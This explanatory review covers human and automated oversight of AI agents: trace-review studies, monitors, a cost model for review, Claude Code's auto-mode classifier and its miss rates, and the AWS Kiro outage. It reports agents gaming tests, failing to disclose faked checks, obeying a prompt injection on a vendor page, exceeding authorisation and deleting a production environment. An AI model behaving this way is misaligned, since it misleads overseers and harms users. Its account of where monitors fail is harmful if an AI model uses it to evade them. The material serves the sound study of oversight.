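The new interface helped people find errors about 15% faster but didn't help them find more. The two extra correct judgements both came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the original trace. Participants who missed an error became much surer that the answer was right. All of these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. Of the reported effects, only the increase in confidence has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The gain in speed could be due to chance.

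Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest the green ticks as one possible cause of the false confidence. They based the list on the agent's own reasoning, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick beside it. The tick beside "account matched" on the clerk's screen has the same problem. The researchers also point out that participants could use a web browser and often redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences in the results. People who wanted a quick check in daily life would probably not do this, and might rely on the ticks even more.

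### Checking against a standard

In a biology lab that Passi and Singh observed, an agent got the right answer by the wrong method. It had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. With another batch of flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong answer.

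This seems to conflict with the user studies, where paying attention to the process misled people. The difference is probably that the biologists had a specific standard, "compute per fly, then average", and could see that the agent had skipped a step. Participants who called a process reasonable were often judging whether it resembled what they might have done. When a known rule applies to a step, the reviewer's screen should therefore show that rule next to the evidence. For the supplier file, that could mean showing the two firms' tax numbers beside every proposed merger.

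In a task about how flies walk, the lab's lead researcher also plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as a visual check. A walking fly alternates them, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent started classifying movements. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can miss errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so passing data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

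Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four conditions:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails;
- observation of its actions as well as its results;
- control over its tools, data and permissions;
- intervention in time to correct a failure.

They argue that intervention depends on the other three, and that developers tend to provide intervention without the others because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. The clerk, for example, could reject any of the Northgate requests but couldn't see that the merger had combined two real firms.

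More information doesn't automatically improve observation. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. To audit the answer, a user would have had to read all 90 messages the agents exchanged, a total of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend that developers show the few cues on which a person can act, and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. But links to the evidence help only if people follow them and recognise what they find. The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar design, which saved time but didn't improve accuracy.

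The report also argues that organisations should give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Otherwise, the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The fieldwork makes the four conditions plausible but doesn't measure their effects. It describes specialists testing agents, who had more time and expertise than most users and examined most runs after the runs had finished.

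### Finding the evidence automatically

Software could select the parts of a trace that most need a person's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can find decisions by a coding agent that the user should verify, along with the evidence for them. Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- The researchers removed requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to identify important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered.
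- They changed how a program behaved in ways that its existing tests didn't detect, such as scoring answers by similarity instead of exact match, and the monitor had to find the changes.
- They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify the decision from the record before the objection.

The proposed method, an evidence-grounded behaviour graph, reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. It groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, links related groups, and keeps a reference from every item to the original text. Fixed rules build the graph without a language model, so it adds no new summary that could be wrong. This is an advantage over a list of ticks based on the agent's own reasoning.

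In the real sessions, all eight models found relevant evidence more often with the graph than with the original record, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The best models reached 61%. For the hidden changes to programs, every model also scored higher at locating the altered code. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finding the evidence and understanding it were separate skills. With the graph, one of the other GPT-5.6 models found relevant evidence in more of the real sessions but became slightly worse at describing the decision that the user needed to verify. The best score for describing these decisions was only 0.52, so a reviewer who looked only at what such a monitor flagged would still miss many important decisions.

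Averaged across three models, the monitor found relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of real sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, it found evidence in 53% of the longest third. Automated help is therefore less reliable on the long records that people are least able to read themselves.

Sun and colleagues also connected the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent's checks of an online service passed only because they reused stored responses instead of sending live requests. In another, test data had leaked into a model's training, so its score appeared to improve. Codex disclosed these problems only when the review was added. These cases show how the method could direct a user to a specific claim and the record that contradicts it. But they are only demonstrations, and the benchmark tested AI monitors,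 not people. A user study would have to measure how many errors reviewers catch with the flagged evidence, and how confident they are about the ones they miss.

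## How designers trade efficiency against supervision

Reviewing an agent's actions takes people's time, but each action that skips review carries some risk of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) combines review time and risk in a formula for how much of an agent's work people should review. The formula is too simple to set a company's policy, but it shows what the policy depends on.

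### A cost model for review

Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of one review, and h the harm to expect from one unreviewed action. Because h is an average, it is 30 cents if one payment in 100 goes wrong and each error costs $30. The last quantity, b, is the strength of propagation, meaning how much the harm grows when an error can spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

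c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + b × a).

The first part is the cost of reviews and the rest is the harm. If b is zero, it is cheapest to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. With propagation, each further cut in reviews does more harm than the one before. Leaving one more action unreviewed saves c but adds h + 2bha in harm. The total cost is lowest where these are equal, which gives

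a = (c − h) / (2bh).

If the result is below zero, people should review everything, and if it is above one, they should review nothing. The table assumes that a review costs $1 and b is 1.5.

| Harm per unreviewed action | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost per action at that share | Cost per action with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.30 | 78% | $0.73 | $0.75 |
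| $0.80 | 8% | $0.99 | $2.00 |
| $1.20 | 0% | $1.00 | $3.00 |

(The book links the 78% to harm of a third of the review cost, but a third gives 67%.)

Reviewing everything costs $1 an action in every row because the model assumes that a review prevents all harm. The exact optimum matters less than the formula suggests, since it saves only two cents over no reviews at 30 cents of harm, and one cent over reviewing everything at 80 cents. Choosing the wrong extreme is much more expensive. A company that skipped all reviews in the 80-cent case would double its costs.

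### Propagation and coupling

Coupling affects the model mainly through the variable b. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

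In the invoice system, b is close to zero if a misread account number affects only the invoice it came from. It is much higher if the reading agent also saves the number in the shared supplier file, because every later payment to that supplier then goes to the wrong account. With h at 30 cents and c at $1, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 100% when b is 0.5, 78% when it is 1.5 and 39% when it is 3, where the clerk has to review the other 61%. The company could instead keep new account numbers out of the shared file until the clerk has confirmed them, which takes one review per new number.

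Looser coupling doesn't always lower the cost. If a buffer hides an error for three weeks, h rises because each error does more damage before anyone notices. And b can be high even when the agents never exchange anything, since copies of one model may all misread the same kind of invoice.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the figures only illustrate its shape. Its largest omission is that reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches only a share s of them, the company has to pay for 1/s reviews to remove as much harm as one perfect review would. Any reviewing is then worth its cost only if

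s > c / (h × (1 + 2b)).

With b at 1.5, a reviewer saves more than they cost only if they catch more than 83% of errors when the expected harm is 30 cents, or more than 31% when it is 80 cents. A reviewer who misses some errors may need to do more reviews than a perfect one, because the missed errors spread. In the 80-cent case, someone who catches 60% of errors should review everything, while someone who catches 30% costs more than they save. Reviewers also tire, so s, the share of errors they catch, falls as they do more reviews.

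The model also treats all actions as alike, but which actions people review can matter far more than how many. Suppose 10 actions in 100 would each do $5 of harm on average, the other 90 would each do five cents, and errors don't spread. Reviewing everything costs $100, and reviewing nothing costs $54.50. Reviewing only the 10 dangerous actions costs $14.50, including the harm from the other 90.

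Some harm falls on outsiders, such as a supplier who can't pay staff because an invoice went astray. A company that counts only its own losses in h will review too little. Darapaneni and colleagues also limit the choice of a in two ways. The law may require a person to review certain actions whatever the cost, and a company can't review more than its staff can handle.

They also suggest a ceiling on spending. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Applying this limit to human review is doubtful, and it conflicts with the book's own model. In the 80-cent case, the best policy is to spend 92 cents per action on reviews to guard against a $2 loss, or 46% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, whereas the book's model assumes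 that every review is equally effective.

### What oversight costs in practice

Published figures on the cost of supervising agents are scarce, and most come from companies with something to sell. The most widely repeated one, from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), is that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer service agent. Token charges account for another 20% to 25%. If these figures are right, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10% to 13%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by 35% to 38%.

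The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Agents can still save money when people oversee them. McKinsey's illustrative account-opening process uses five to seven agents and two to four teams of human overseers, and it lowers the total cost per customer from about $50 to $150 to about $10 to $30. For onboarding new bank customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of runs. McKinsey cites its own experience and analysis and gives no method, so the figures are best treated as informed estimates.

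Another McKinsey article, *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, claims that one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents, with productivity gains of 200% to 2,000%. By the fan-out formula for robots, if each of the 20 agents needs two minutes of attention at a time, each would have to work acceptably alone for 38 minutes in between. That may be realistic for routine checks on customers, but the claim doesn't cover how many errors the supervisors catch.

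Waiting for a person to approve actions also slows work down. In an Anthropic blog post, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) calls command-by-command review a bottleneck once coding sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic estimates that business users who replaced these approvals with an automated check submit about 25% more code changes. These users chose to switch, so they may have been more productive anyway, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

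### Four ways to arrange supervision

| Design | When a person decides | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Waiting and attention | People stop reading the requests |
| Risk tiers | Before risky actions | Defining and updating the tiers | Low-risk actions can add up to serious harm |
| Restricted environment | When the agent needs access to something outside | Setting up each new tool | Useful work often has to leave the environment |
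| Automated reviewer | After repeated blocks | Extra computation and false blocks | Nobody is alerted to what the reviewer misses |

Requiring approval for every action gives people the most control in principle, but they often turn the requirement off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. It also reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A company that requires approval for everything should therefore check which approvals its staff have turned off.

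Tiers let people concentrate on the actions that could do the most damage. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, recommends sorting a bank's decisions by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A large transfer to a new recipient might need a person's approval, while assembling documents might not. Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint reduces and should revisit the checkpoints as agents take on new tasks.

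In the invoice system, the agents might read and match invoices freely, pay known accounts up to $500 after a short hold, and wait for the clerk before using a new account number. An action's tier depends partly on coupling. A change to a supplier's record is easy to reverse if payments wait overnight, but not if the paying agent uses the new details within a second. A longer hold can therefore move an action into a lower tier. The tiers also need running totals, because 20 payments of $490 to one new supplier are riskier together than any one of them appears.

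A restricted environment, or sandbox, is a deliberate form of loose coupling. It limits what an agent can reach, so people don't have to judge each action inside it. For example, the agents could merge duplicate suppliers in a copy of the file, and the clerk would review the changes before anyone copied them back. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An invoice system would eventually face this problem because it has to connect to the bank.

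*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a more flexible boundary. Developers write one specification that lists an application's agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and sets a "behavioral envelope" of what the application may do. Separate software enforces the envelope, so it doesn't depend on the agents restraining themselves. For example, agents could choose how to match an invoice but could not add a new payment tool. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected mechanisms. As with any such boundary, an agent can still make a bad choice within the limits, such as paying the wrong supplier with a tool it is allowed to use.

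### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode hands most approval decisions to another AI model. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project skip this check. A fast filter allows or flags every other action, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

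The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. Sharing less information makes the check more independent, but the two models may still miss the same problems if the same company trained both.

When an orchestrator hands a task to another agent, that agent receives the instruction as if it were the user's request, so even a task the user never wanted looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handoff. It checks the receiving agent's actions again when the results come back, but it can then only attach a warning.

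Anthropic published these error rates in its March 2026 account.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. The slower check removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified a command as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite its history.

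A person may never learn of these misses. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the table's figures for overeager actions apply. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would correctly block 83, miss 17 and block about 400 harmless ones. The clerk would see a case only if auto mode kept blocking the agent.

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If b is 1.5 in the cost model, reviews that catch 13.6% of errors are worthwhile only when the expected harm per action exceeds 1.8 times the cost of a review.

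The study is useful because it measured a decline in real people's reviews, which Turan's model of a tiring reviewer had to assume. But the testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't their own, so they had less reason to be careful. The result applies to people clicking through requests, not to an engineer reviewing a change to a system they are responsible for. The study also comes from the company that sells the product. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand on an outside test with a much worse result, an 81% miss rate in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

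Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers or staff depend on.

### The AWS outage

A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows how much an AI agent's permissions can matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system that customers used. The tool reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper reported that the tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change. It also reported a second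 outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Amazon, the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

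The explanations for the December event are partly compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the tool may also have made a poor choice within them. Amazon addressed the permissions by requiring peer review for access to production systems. Huang adds that weeks earlier, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. If so, the company was encouraging heavy use before it required a second person's review, though Huang's account omits Amazon's objections.

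In March 2026, Amazon's online shop, which is separate from AWS, reportedly planned a similar requirement. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes a senior vice president's email about a plan for senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a briefing had linked "Gen-AI assisted changes" to a trend of incidents.

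Senior review adds knowledge that a junior engineer may lack, but it takes up senior engineers' limited time. If ten junior engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, senior engineers spend a total of 12.5 hours a day on reviews. The rule as reported also depends on who made the change and whether AI helped, neither of which directly measures risk. A junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction would need approval, while a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the payment system might not.

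### Deliberate friction or supervision of outcomes

Anthropic's data and Amazon's sign-off rule suggest different approaches, and researchers are similarly divided. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They extend Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills and awareness its operators need in an emergency.

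They recommend "strategic points of friction" that make people think at important moments, along with interfaces that help overseers regain their understanding of the task. Employers should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and have them keep up their professional skills. In the invoice system, the clerk might match a few invoices by hand each day before seeing the agents' answers, which would take time the agents were supposed to save.

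The opposing view is that people should supervise outcomes and leave the steps to software. Huang argues that approving operations separately can't show whether the user wanted their combined result. In McKinsey's article on financial crime, people likewise handle only exceptions, oversight and coaching. Anthropic's figures give this view some support, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may be thinking harder about plans, or they may have more preferences about a plan than about a command.

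Both sides reject a stream of routine approvals. They disagree mainly about whether someone who no longer follows the work can still judge its results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and the fruit-fly analysis that passed its test with the wrong method is a good example. Their argument that people's skills decline is less certain for agents, because some of the evidence comes from studies of other uses, such as essay writing with a chatbot.

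Supervising outcomes also requires someone to define the outcome. Huang concedes that most open-ended tasks have no formal specification, so the user in effect lets the agent choose. Software can check whether agents paid each approved invoice once, to the account in the signed contract. But if the goal is to "keep our suppliers happy", the clerk would have to follow some of the work to know whether the agents were succeeding.

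The choice between outcome checks and friction may therefore depend on the task. Outcome checks suit work with a clear and independent test of success. Friction is more useful when success is a matter of judgement, or when the company will need people who can take over. But friction only helps if people respond by thinking, and they could stop doing so out of habit if every payment required a pause.

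### Where the verification work goes

Letting an agent run unsupervised saves less than the cost model implies if someone has to do the checking elsewhere. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the reduced-supervision paradox in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. When people stop watching each step, they depend more on the permissions, records, checkpoints and repair procedures around the agent. Someone has to design these before the work starts and use them when it goes wrong.

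Claude Code illustrates the shift. Anthropic has to build and test the reviewing model, and a company's administrators have to list the servers and code repositories the model should treat as trusted. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers review the finished changes. If the agents produce 25% more changes, the engineers have 25% more to review. The engineers may still save time overall, because one review of a finished change can replace dozens of interruptions. However, that review can't prevent harm an agent caused while making the change.

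Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to find out which of these controls the documents clearly described.

| Control | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| How the agent's access to tools works | 40 |
| Records of its actions | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop it | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
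| How to recover from an error | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

The researchers chose documents with unusually detailed technical descriptions, so the counts don't represent the whole industry. A system may also have controls that its documents omit. Even so, developers seem to publish much more about what agents can do and record than about how to stop or repair their actions.

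Some of the displaced work falls on people who never chose to use the agent. If a travel company's AI agent cancels the wrong booking, the company may have a complete trace while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nobody to ask for a correction. The cost model leaves out the time the passenger spends trying to fix the mistake unless the company decides to include it in c or h.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

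The law limits how far a company can reduce supervision of some systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and stay alert to automation bias and overreliance. Overseers must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the system's outputs.

These requirements concern what people must be able to do, and don't require them to approve every action. In the cost model, they don't set *a* to zero. A company might combine automatic approval with human monitoring, provided the monitoring is effective. Huang criticises the article for not specifying whether oversight should apply to single operations or to their combined outcome. The clerk's approvals in the Northgate merger would be a difficult case.

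The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An invoice system would probably not count as high-risk, but high-risk systems pose the same workload problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it at each decision.
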